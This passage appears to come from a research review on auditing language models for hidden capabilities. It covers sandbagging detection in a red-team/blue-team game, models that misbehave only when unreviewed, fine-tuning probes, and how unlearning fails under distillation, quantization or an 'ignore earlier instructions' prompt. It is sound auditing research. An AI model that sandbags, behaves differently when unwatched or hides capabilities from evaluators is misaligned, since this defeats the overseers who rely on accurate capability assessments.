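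Greenblatt and colleagues used the same questions to choose the number of passes and to compute the final score, so their results are probably slightly too high. They chose from only three options and the gains were so large that this can't explain the main finding. Their reinforcement learning needed more tuning. They tried three batch sizes for the method described above and three learning rates for another, and they couldn't get a third method to work properly.

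Grafting had few settings to tune because Le and colleagues fixed the number of layers at five and read the honest value directly from the data. The attention-head method has more, because a tester must decide how many links to keep, how to group the heads and how many to switch off. The number of links matters fairly little, since keeping anywhere from 15 to 35 percent of them gave similar rankings of the heads.

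An auditor may find these methods harder to tune. The 400 tuning questions were useful because the models were sandbagging on them. If a model hides only one dangerous skill, a harmless set of questions may give the auditor nothing to tune on.

### Can auditors tell which models are sandbagging?

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic test by the UK AI Security Institute and partners. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a trigger. The other three were benign. The red team also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits to mislead the auditors.

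A blue team of three or four people had to decide which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. It didn't know how the red team had made the models, and it could compare them only with one small model it knew to be honest. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had 80 more and could also train the models.

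The table shows the blue team's confidence that each model was sandbagging. An answer counted as correct if the confidence was at least 90 percent for a sandbagging model or at most 50 percent for a benign one.

| Model | True status | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
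| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about only one model in phase one and two in phase two. After phase one, it concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. It was right about Oak, but its strongest suspicion was about a test on which Oak was not sandbagging. Yew was essentially the trusted comparison model in disguise, but the team expected a more capable model and so found much of Yew's behavior suspicious.

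The scoring rules may have encouraged the team to exaggerate its confidence, since it couldn't win with cautious estimates. Even so, the ranking in phase one was poor, and the model that sandbagged most widely was at the bottom.

Many of the mistakes came from prompting. The team tried worked examples and 16 system prompts, and looked for unusually large gains. But prompts helped Cedar less than they helped Yew or the trusted comparison model. Different benign models also responded to different prompts, so the trusted model was a poor guide to normal gains.

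The team also trained probes, simple classifiers that run on a model's activations, to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave consistently high readings for Cedar, but they also reacted to some of the harmless habits. The team had no reliable way to separate the two effects, so it gave the probes little weight.

### What one demonstration revealed

In phase two, the blue team fine-tuned models on a single correct demonstration from a test, written by a stronger model. The team trained for many passes over this example and kept the stage of training that gave the largest gain. Cedar then scored higher than it did with its password, and the team correctly concluded that Cedar was sandbagging.

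The team ran out of time before it could do the same for Oak on the hacking challenges where Oak was sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues tried this after the game, outside the blind test, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. One demonstration was therefore enough to bring out the full hidden performance of both sandbagging models.

The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so much of the gain came from something other than removing the lock. Training may also have improved Oak's ability at the task or taught it to use the tools properly. An auditor who treated the whole gain as sandbagging would have greatly overestimated how much Oak was holding back.

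Benign models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, which is one reason the team kept suspecting it. The trusted comparison model gained 10 points on part of a reasoning test. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100 percent because the opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. Keeping the stage with the largest gain probably inflated some of the smaller improvements.

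Training on demonstrations from one test revealed hidden capability on other tests in Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but not in Oak, which sandbagged on only one test. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training transferred easily between subjects, but this may therefore depend on the model underperforming in all of them. Training the models to stop refusing requests had no effect on either model's sandbagging.

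### Why is eliciting easier than detecting?

Eliciting a capability only requires an auditor to raise the model's score, but detecting sandbagging also requires explaining why the score was low. A model might improve because training removed a deliberate lock, taught it the right format or fixed a problem with its tool use, and the gain can look the same in each case.

This makes false alarms a serious problem when sandbagging is rare. Suppose that 5 percent of models sandbag, and that training on one demonstration produces a large gain in all of them and in 20 percent of benign models. The probability that a model with a large gain was sandbagging is then

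0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.21

About four in five of the flagged models would not be sandbagging, even though the method caught every model that was. The 20 percent figure is illustrative, since Taylor and colleagues studied too few models to estimate the real rate.

This may not matter much for an audit of dangerous capabilities. If one harmless demonstration makes a model good at designing attacks, the auditor should record the higher score, whatever caused the earlier, lower one. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples from each test to remove any sandbagging, without first trying to prove it exists.

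Detection matters more when the question is whether to trust the model or its developer. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a model with bad aims might also deliberately do poor work when helping with safety research or checking another model's output. A high score after fine-tuning wouldn't show whether the original model would do this.

### Do planted locks resemble real sandbagging?

All of these model organisms hide a capability because somebody trained or told them to. Sandbagging could also develop during training without anybody intending it, and there are several reasons to think this kind might be harder to undo.

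A password lock is a simple rule, whereas sandbagging that arises naturally might vary case by case. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that they trained their locked models to do the hidden task well, which probably made the capability easier to elicit. Even without the password, the models made a real attempt at the task and sometimes succeeded, so reinforcement learning had good answers to reward. A naturally sandbagging model might never produce one.

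Greenblatt and colleagues checked whether their locks were unusually shallow by training very small models with a lock from the start, instead of adding one to a finished model. These models took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the number was still small. The task was artificial and used sequences of digits, so the result is only weak evidence about large models.

Le and colleagues came a little closer to natural sandbagging by using reinforcement learning. They rewarded a model for wrong answers when the prompt suggested an evaluation and for right answers otherwise, without giving it a password. Grafting recovered 99 percent of the gap. In another version, where the model wrote its answers freely, grafting failed in three of four runs. The researchers rewarded sandbagging in both versions, so neither shows what happens when it arises by itself.

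Their most worrying result for auditors is that each way of producing sandbagging affected a different direction in the activations. A direction taken from models told to sandbag recovered almost none of the hidden capability in models trained to sandbag. Success against a planted lock is therefore weak evidence that the same settings would work on a lock that arose in another way.

Real sandbagging could also be easier to catch. A model that decides to sandbag may reason about it in writing, where an auditor can read it. Taylor and colleagues deliberately excluded this possibility by letting the red team train the behavior directly into the weights. But a model that can reason about its situation might also resist attempts to elicit its capabilities.

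Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to model a developer who wants to deceive an auditor. In *AI Models Can Provably Hide Arbitrary Capabilities*, Draguns, Motwani and colleagues (2026) prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, a developer can hide some capabilities from any feasible search, even one with full access to the weights.

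## Did tuning reveal a capability or teach it?

When a model's score rises after fine-tuning, the skill may already have been in the weights, or it may have come from the training data. Some of the benign models in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game also improved after training, so a gain alone doesn't show that a model was hiding anything.

Someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a skill the model already had, but if tuning taught the skill, anyone else who wants it also needs suitable training data. The distinction also matters for tests of unlearning, because a test that re-teaches the forgotten material would make any unlearning method look like a failure.

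Scores alone can't show whether tuning revealed a capability or taught it. A model that has a skill but doesn't show it and a model that lacks the skill can both score at chance before training and 80 percent after. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much the training had to add.

### How small can the update be?

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, treated elicitation as fine-tuning under a limit on information. They trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters (the individual numbers in a model's weights) and measured how much of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one this recovered.

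Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent. For comparison, the LoRA example in the first section trained about 131,000 parameters for a single matrix. The share of the gap recovered follows an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grows. This pattern held across several task types, model sizes and model families.

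When a small update is enough for a model to show a skill, that is evidence the model already had it, because the update can hold little new information. One hundred 16-bit parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, which is about two sentences of plain text. Two hundred bytes seem too few to contain a general method for solving mathematics problems, but they could easily contain a signal to use a method the model already has. Randomly choosing which parameters to update strengthens the evidence, because the choice then adds no information about the task. Even trying 40 random choices and keeping the best would add only log2(40), or about 5.3 bits.

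The strength of this evidence depends on how much information the skill would take to teach, which nobody can measure directly. An answer format or a trick such as always picking the longest option might take only a few bits, so a tiny update that raises a multiple-choice score may have taught the model a trick. The evidence is much stronger when the model has to write long, correct solutions to new problems.

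The opposite results are less informative. If training 100 parameters does nothing, a different 100 might have worked, or the skill might need 10,000. A large update isn't evidence that tuning taught the skill either, because ordinary fine-tuning can change billions of parameters even when the model only needed the right answer format.

### Counting bits during training

The size of an update limits how much a model could have learned, but the model may have learned much less. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much useful information training extracted from the data. The measure relies on a standard result from information theory. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, a code based on the model's predictions needs −log2(p) bits to record that answer. It needs two bits when the probability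 is 25 percent and about 0.1 bits when it is 93 percent.

On the first pass through the training data, the tester records what each answer costs just before the model trains on it. The excess description length (EDL) is then

EDL = (total cost of the n training answers) − n × (average cost of a new answer after training)

Suppose two models train on 100 four-option questions. Both start at two bits per answer and finish at 0.1. The first reaches 0.1 after five examples, so its total is 5 × 2 + 95 × 0.1 = 19.5 bits. Its EDL is that total minus 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits, which leaves 9.5 bits. The second improves evenly over all 100 examples, averaging 1.05 bits each, so its EDL is 105 − 10 = 95 bits. Both models have the same bits per answer before and after training, but the second needed ten times as much information.

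A model that already has a skill needs few bits because it only has to learn what the task calls for. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", which could correctly be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example can show which kind of answer the tester wants. Teaching a new skill usually takes longer because the skill has several parts. If it has ten equally common parts and each example covers one at random, a model needs about 29 examples on average to see them all. Donoway and colleagues therefore expect EDL per example to fall steadily with more data when training reveals a skill, and to rise at first when training teaches one.

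They report this pattern in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion weights. In their most convincing test, they controlled whether the skill was present by first teaching models a related skill, such as multiplication in a different notation, and then training them on the target task. This reduced the information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100. When they shuffled the answers in the training data, EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should when there is nothing to learn. *Bits That Count* (2026), which uses the same measure, also finds that a few bits in a single example can unlock much of a model's best performance on tasks including science questions and multi-step reasoning.

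EDL depends on the learning rate and other training settings, so an auditor can only compare models that went through the same procedure. Learning the answer format also produces a quick early improvement that can hide the pattern from learning the skill itself, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer and leaving out fixed wording such as "The answer is". Their theory covers only training on example answers, so it doesn't yet apply to reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used in its worst-case test of gpt-oss.

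Another approach is to fine-tune models of different sizes on the same data. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 substantially improved the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Instruct, while the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights gained little or got worse. This suggests that the largest model already had part of the skill, but it can't rule out teaching, because large models may learn more from the same examples. A model of the same size that lacks the skill would be a better control.

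### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to behavior. An auditor may suspect that a model has a bad habit, such as agreeing with flawed reasoning, but not know which situations trigger it. Almost any capable model can produce such answers, so the method tests how readily the model picks up the habit.

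The auditor first collects a few hundred blatant examples of the behavior. A program then fine-tunes copies of the model on them, updating a random fraction p of the trainable parameters in each copy, typically for 100 steps. At regular intervals, a second language model scores the copy's answers to new prompts. The auditor repeats this for a range of fractions, such as 0.5, 5, 10, 25 and 100 percent, and calculates a ratio that Kane and colleagues call Recovered Elicitability:

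R(p) = (score after training a fraction p) / (score after training all the parameters)

If a model scores 48 with 5 percent of the parameters and 80 with all of them, R is 0.6. Dividing by the second score accounts for some behaviors being harder to learn than others.

The ratio can mislead if the model already shows the behavior fairly often. A model that scores 40 before training and 80 after full training would have an R of 0.5 even if the limited training did nothing. Kane and colleagues mostly used behaviors that the models rarely showed beforehand. For one experiment, they also report the share of the gap recovered, which subtracts the starting score. Auditors should do the same.

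R is hard to interpret without a comparison. A control model is similar in size to the target, and the auditor believes it lacks the behavior. A control dataset contains examples of a different behavior that the auditor has no reason to expect in the target. If the target has the suspected behavior, its R for that behavior should be higher than R for the controls.

The difference between the two models disappears at both ends of the range. Neither learns anything when too few parameters are tuned, and both learn the behavior when all of them are, because a few hundred blatant examples are enough to teach it from scratch. The auditor doesn't know in advance which fractions in between will show the difference, so they have to test the whole range.

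Even five percent of the LoRA parameters for a 27-billion-weight model can be millions of numbers, which is ample room to store a new behavior. The evidence from limited-parameter fine-tuning therefore comes almost entirely from the comparison with controls, unlike in the experiments with 100 parameters.

| Target | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five model organisms made from Qwen3-8B | Matched models without the behavior | Clear difference for all five, mostly largest at 3–10% |
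| Seven AuditBench models | Qwen3-14B, their untuned version | Clearest difference at 10–20% |
| Gemma3-27b-it, apparent emotional distress | Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B | Clear difference at 15–25% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, claiming to have run code | Angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs | R of 0.64 against 0.00 for both controls at 5% |

The five model organisms misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. Kane and colleagues tried ten prompting attacks, with 100 answers each, and could not tell these models from their controls. They could tell them apart with limited-parameter fine-tuning, without using the trigger. They also trained each organism on examples of all five behaviors, updating 5 percent of the parameters. Four organisms learned their own behavior almost fully but not the other behaviors. The fifth had learned to leave lists of tasks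 unfinished, which no model picked up well at 5 percent.

The organisms' original training had included answers much like these examples, which may have made the test too easy. The experiment with AuditBench, a set of models that other researchers trained to have hidden behaviors, partly addresses this by using examples that were related to each behavior but did not show the behavior itself. For instance, one model invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety, and the examples for it added a wrong author to a reference the user had supplied.

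But Kane and colleagues used only seven of the 13 AuditBench models they screened. Each had to show its trained behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than Qwen3-14B did. The six that failed include one trained to subtly favor Russian interests and one trained to subtly promote itself. The results therefore provide no evidence about subtle behaviors, which an auditor would find hardest to catch by other means.

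Nobody deliberately planted the behaviors in Gemma and Qwen3.6, so those tests are more realistic. The result for Qwen3.6 also matches an independent prompt search by Chowdhury and colleagues, which found prompts that led the model to claim it had run code, but none that produced the two control behaviors. The results for Gemma are less consistent. Recovering its full level of distress took 15 to 25 percent of the parameters in one experiment, but only 5 percent in another that used the same examples. Auditors should therefore not assume that a fraction that worked once will work again.

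The method takes little computing power. The experiments on the five organisms took 993 runs and about 291 GPU-hours, or 18 minutes per run. The method's accuracy in practice is unknown, because Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit or measure how often it raises false alarms. The auditor also has to guess the behavior to write examples, and a positive result doesn't reveal what triggers the behavior.

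The main limitation for capability audits is that these experiments cover only behaviors the models could already produce. Donoway and colleagues' results make it plausible that a hidden skill would also show up as faster learning, but these experiments don't test that.

### When the test supplies the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that some tests of unlearning add information to the model that is then counted as recovered knowledge. They think current tests can make unlearning look more or less successful than it was. They do see signs of weak unlearning in one experiment they cite, where RMU lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 64.4 to 29.9 percent. Fine-tuning on five examples from outside the forgotten material raised it back to 62.4 percent, though so few examples on other material could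 hardly have taught the model that much biology.

Feng and colleagues question tests in which a program optimizes a string of text to put before every question. A 100-token string, with about 32,000 possible tokens at each position, can hold 100 × log2(32,000), or about 1,500 bits. In earlier work, a string of this length brought an unlearned model to nearly 55 percent on the roughly 1,300 four-option questions of WMDP-Bio. Feng and colleagues estimate that storing the answers to 55 percent of the questions, at 2 bits each, would take 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or about 1,430 bits, so the string had enough room to hold them.

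This calculation shows only that the string could have held them. The program had optimized it on fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits. But the program also used the model's internal values from before unlearning, so information could have come from them.

Feng and colleagues tested whether a string can add information. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP-Bio test until it overfitted, then used seven questions to optimize a string on that copy. When they gave the string to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. They conclude that a string can inject knowledge, but some of the gain could be ordinary elicitation. Optimizing a second string directly on the original model would help separate the two.

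Fine-tuning can also raise scores on facts that a model could not have known. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the 200 invented authors in the TOFU benchmark and tested Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed. Training on 100 to 500 of the questions significantly improved its accuracy on the others, probably because the correct answers share some pattern unrelated to the authors. If the split did not keep each author's ten questions together, the model may also have learned about the tested authors during training. In either case, an auditor could easily mistake the gain for recovered knowledge.

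Results also depend on how answers are scored. With an optimized string, an unlearned model scored 53.9 percent on WMDP-Bio when the program compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but 26.3 percent when the model had to write its answer. After fine-tuning, unlearned models showed much more recovery when scored by answer letter than by the probability of the full answer text. Tests can also err by missing knowledge that remains. Recovery tended to take fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data, so an auditor who uses a different format may conclude that the knowledge is gone.

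This critique weakens findings that rest only on multiple-choice accuracy, including those of Che and colleagues. It doesn't overturn them, because a single step of fine-tuning often raised accuracy sharply, though a shortcut could still explain the increase.

Feng and colleagues recommend that testers limit how much information a test can add, state that limit and report results in several answer formats. The most direct control is to run the same procedure on a model that never had the knowledge. If the target gains 30 points and this control gains 12, the training data or a shortcut can probably account for about 12 of the target's 30 points. The other 18 are better evidence of knowledge the target already had. Training a large control model from scratch would be very expensive, but existing models trained on filtered data, like those in *Deep Ignorance*, could serve as controls for some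 subjects.

### Checklist of controls

An auditor who only needs an open-weight model's worst-case score can also count a skill that tuning taught, if an attacker could get similar training data. To claim that the original model already had the skill, the auditor should use several of the controls below, because each leaves another explanation open. The second control is based on the finding by Greenblatt and colleagues that training on programming can unlock mathematical ability.

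| Control | How to interpret the result |
|---|---|
| Train a similar model that lacks the skill on the same data | An equal gain suggests that the training supplied the skill or a shortcut |
| Train the target on a different subject | A gain on the suspected skill can't come from the facts in the training data |
| Shuffle the correct answers in the training data | Any gain that remains did not depend on learning those answers |
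| Vary the number of examples and trainable parameters | A large gain from a tiny update suggests that the skill was already there |
| Keep all questions about one person, source or topic on the same side of the training and test split | A gain that disappears came from overlap between the two sets |
| Remove the questions and leave only the answer options | A score above guessing reveals a shortcut |
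| Score answer letters, full answer text and free writing | A gain in only one format is weak evidence of knowledge |
| Estimate how many bits the prompt or update can hold | If the test answers would fit, the auditor needs other evidence |
| Repeat with several random seeds and identical training settings | A difference that changes sign between seeds may be due to chance |

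## What happens to a model's capabilities when it is distilled, quantized or pruned?

Distilling, quantizing or pruning a model tends to reduce its general ability, but the effect on specific capabilities can be less obvious. Distillation can fail to pass on a skill that was still hidden in the teacher's weights, and quantization can bring back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. Test results for the original model may therefore not hold for the version that people use.

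### What a student learns from its teacher

In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them. A more informative kind uses the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Training then reduces the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's:

KL = Σ pT(v) × log2( pT(v) / pS(v) )

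Here pT(v) and pS(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum covers all tokens. If the teacher gives "yes" 80 percent and "no" 20 percent, while the student gives each 50 percent, the divergence is 0.8 × log2(1.6) + 0.2 × log2(0.4), or about 0.28 bits. The divergence is zero when both models give every token the same probability.

This objective compares the models' outputs only on the text used for training. If the teacher can use Korean but its outputs on that text never include any, the student isn't trained to use it. A student that starts with random weights will therefore probably lack the skill. But if the student starts as a copy of an existing model, it already has that model's capabilities, and distillation may change only how it behaves.

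### Matching behavior without removing the capability

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested how much the starting weights matter. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text and treated Korean as the capability to remove. They also trained an ideal model on the English text alone. In a parallel experiment, the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

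The researchers trained the bilingual model to imitate the ideal one, on both Korean and English text, until their outputs were almost identical. They also trained a second student, starting from random weights, to imitate the same ideal model. Then they fine-tuned both students and the ideal model on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates, and compared each model's fastest relearning.

The student that had once been bilingual relearned Korean quickly. The student with random starting weights learned it about as slowly as the ideal model, which had never seen Korean. The arithmetic experiment showed the same pattern. An auditor could hardly have told these models apart by prompting alone, because their outputs were almost the same. Only fine-tuning showed that one of them still had most of what it needed to use Korean.

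In practice, a developer doesn't have an ideal model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with teachers treated with one of three ordinary unlearning methods. Students with random starting weights relearned more slowly than their unlearned teachers, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data.

The student's resistance to relearning also depended on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the best teacher got 80 percent of the addition and subtraction problems right and 1.3 percent of the multiplication and division problems. A teacher unlearned with RMU scored 62 and 6.8 percent, and its student was less resistant to relearning. A teacher that still shows some of an unwanted skill can probably pass part of it on to its student.

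### Damaging the weights instead of starting again

Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computing power. Lee and colleagues' alternative, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), makes a copy of the unlearned model, damages the copy's weights and then repairs it by distillation from the undamaged model. It changes each weight as follows:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × N

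N is a random number, α sets the amount of damage, and β sets the size of the noise. When α is 0, nothing changes. When α and β are both 1, the copy starts again from random weights. With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and N = 0.05, a weight of 0.40 becomes (0.4 × 0.40) + (0.6 × 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.16 + 0.003 = 0.163. Most of the damage comes from shrinking the weight, which α controls. α also mattered much more than β in the experiments.

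The repair continued until the copy had regained at least 95 percent of the teacher's performance on the skills to be kept, or had seen all the original training data once. More damage slowed the relearning of removed skills but made the repair take longer. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. Lee and colleagues report that it used 60 to 80 percent of the compute needed for that retraining and required labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data.

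The compute saving may be smaller than it appears, because they measured compute in training steps. Each distillation step also requires running the teacher, which would add roughly a third to the compute if the teacher is the same size as the student. The total would then be between 80 and 107 percent of the compute needed for retraining. Not having to label all the data would still be a major advantage.

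UNDO's results were less impressive on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, using the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity and seven relearning tests. It slowed relearning in both subjects, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88 percent on average, and other robust unlearning methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they distilled for too short a time, on text equal to only 0.015 percent of the original training data. So far, there is much stronger evidence that distillation can remove Korean from a tiny model than that it can remove hazardous knowledge from a useful one.

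### When the student keeps its original weights

*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) uses distillation for unlearning. The student starts with the same weights as the teacher, not random ones, but only the teacher gets a prompt telling it to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. The student learns to imitate the teacher's scores for the first token of each answer. Training used only 100 questions about the books and 100 about other subjects.

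The table shows how closely the models' answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The starting model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Test | Original | Original with the instruction | DUET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions about Harry Potter | 40.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| The same, after a prompt to ignore earlier instructions | 40.6 | 37.6 | 7.3 |
| Questions on other subjects | 84.3 | 80.1 | 78.3 |

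Telling the model to ignore earlier instructions easily undid the unlearning in the teacher but had little effect on the student. Zhong and colleagues had more success when they presented the questions as academic research or help with fan fiction. The student trained with DUET then revealed the information in about 36 percent of attempts, slightly less often than models trained with three other unlearning methods (38 to 44 percent).

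DUET lowered the accuracy of another model, Zephyr-7B, on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7 to 29.4 percent, close to guessing. Zhong and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge. It probably would, because Lee and colleagues' student models relearned Korean quickly when they kept their original weights. After DUET training, the Llama model's most likely first words in answer to a Harry Potter question included "Unfortunately" and "None", which suggests it had learned to refuse.

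An auditor should find out which weights a distilled model started from. If those weights came from an existing model, the auditor should search over fine-tuning settings as thoroughly as for any other fine-tuned model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up a trait that its training data never mentions. In an example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher told "You love owls" continues short sequences of numbers. A student that starts from the same base model trains on those sequences and often begins to name owls when asked about animals.

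*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the original work on this effect by Cloud and colleagues. Cloud and colleagues found mathematically that, under certain conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's if both models started from the same weights. They did not find the effect between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that shared starting weights were necessary.

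Tang and colleagues found that the effect can occur without them, but is usually much weaker. They used versions of Pythia, a family of small open models, that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. For each combination, they trained many students on number sequences and counted those that favored the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The last column of the table gives the median rise in the probability of naming that animal, for only the students that passed this test.

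| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The results in all four rows are well above chance. The researchers also found transfer between Pythia and a model with a different architecture. Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models appeared only after enough training to damage the student's general language ability, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary distillation.

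Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's original model when the students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its number sequences. This is less surprising, since the probabilities can include the animal's name even when the text does not. Leaving animal names out of the training objective greatly reduced the effect.

It is also unclear how reliable the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With one LoRA setting, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers, up from 8.9 percent before training, but in only 12.9 percent when tested without the system prompt used in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. Tang and colleagues did find it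 after training all the weights, but in a much smaller model. Auditors looking for inherited traits should at least test the student with the system prompt used in its training.

These experiments tested preferences, mostly for animals, rather than skills. Learning to multiply would take much more information than learning to favor owls, because the student already knows what an owl is. Lee and colleagues' students with random starting weights were slow to relearn the skills that their teachers had suppressed. Subliminal learning shows that a student can learn more than is visible in its training data, but it is weak evidence that a dangerous skill could pass through lists of numbers.

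### Why quantization can undo unlearning

Suppose a weight is 0.43 before unlearning and 0.41 after. If quantization rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, both become 0.4, and the change disappears. If this happens to most of the weights, the quantized model will be much like a quantized copy of the original, and will still contain the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

The steps in eight-bit quantization are one sixteenth as large as those in four-bit quantization. In this example the step would be 0.00625, so the two weights would round to 0.43125 and 0.4125, and most of the change would remain.

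The rule in *QUAIL* (2026) that changes smaller than half a step disappear is only approximate. With a step of 0.10, a weight that moves from 0.46 to 0.44 crosses the boundary at 0.45, so its rounded value falls from 0.5 to 0.4. For a weight at a random position, a change of 0.02 has a 20 percent chance of crossing a boundary, so rounding erases most small changes and enlarges a few to a full step.

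Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that unlearning methods deliberately make small changes to avoid damaging the rest of the model. The unlearning benchmarks the paper cites use learning rates of at most 0.00001, compared with a peak of 0.0003 in the original training of Llama 3 8B.

The researchers tested the effect on models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and then made to unlearn them. They used two unlearning methods: gradient ascent, which trains a model to give the unwanted text a lower probability, and negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats that text as an example of a bad answer. To protect general ability, they combined each method with either further training on other text or a penalty for changing the model's predictions on that other text.

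One test gave the models the start of a passage from the novels and measured how closely they reproduced what came next. A score of 100 would be a perfect match.

| Version | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent with further training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with further training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
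| NPO with a penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

Eight-bit quantization made little difference, but four-bit quantization brought back much of the text in three of the four unlearned models. The control in the last row, a model that had never trained on the novels, did not score higher after four-bit quantization, so the text must have remained in the unlearned models' weights.

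Zhang and colleagues report that, across unlearning methods that protected general ability, models at full precision kept 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget, compared with 83 percent after four-bit quantization. The 83 percent seems to be measured against the quantized original model. For example, they report that gradient ascent with a penalty led to about 89 percent recovery on the novels, which matches the quantized unlearned model's score of 75.6 divided by the quantized original's 85.3. Measured against the full-precision original, recovery would be 76 percent. The recovery is large on either measure, but auditors should state which baseline they use.

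Quantization also weakened the original model, whose score on related material that unlearning was meant to preserve fell from 66.9 to 65.7 at eight bits and to 50.5 at four bits. But the model unlearned by gradient ascent with a penalty improved on this material, from 33.7 at full precision to 51.3 at four bits, close to the original model's four-bit score. Quantization had apparently undone both the forgetting and the accompanying damage, as one would expect if rounding had erased most of the changes that unlearning made to the weights.

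The choice of four-bit method hardly mattered. Unlike simple rounding, the more advanced methods GPTQ and AWQ use calibration data, which is sample text that helps to choose how to round the weights. On the news articles, gradient ascent with a penalty scored 14.1 at full precision, 33.8 after simple rounding, 33.2 with GPTQ and 33.7 with AWQ.

### Can unlearning survive quantization?

One remedy is to make larger changes to the weights. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate but changed only the parts of the model most closely connected to the unwanted text. With this remedy, gradient ascent with a penalty scored 16.6 on the novels at full precision and 16.4 at four bits, so quantization no longer restored the unwanted text. However, the four-bit model scored 35.5 on the material it was supposed to remember, compared with 51.3 without the remedy. Another combination scored almost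 zero on a test of truthfulness. The results were also very sensitive to the settings, which the researchers chose from 45 options.

Later work confirms the problem and suggests other remedies. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also found that unlearning often failed when Llama-2-7B was quantized to four bits but mostly survived at eight. It proposes unlearning through LoRA instead of changing all the weights. *QUAIL* found recovery of unlearned knowledge above 80 percent in some settings. Its remedy pushes the model's outputs further from those it should unlearn, which makes the weight changes more likely to cross a rounding boundary. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights that small rounding errors can shift without bringing back much of the forgotten knowledge. It reports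 less recovery across several quantization methods.

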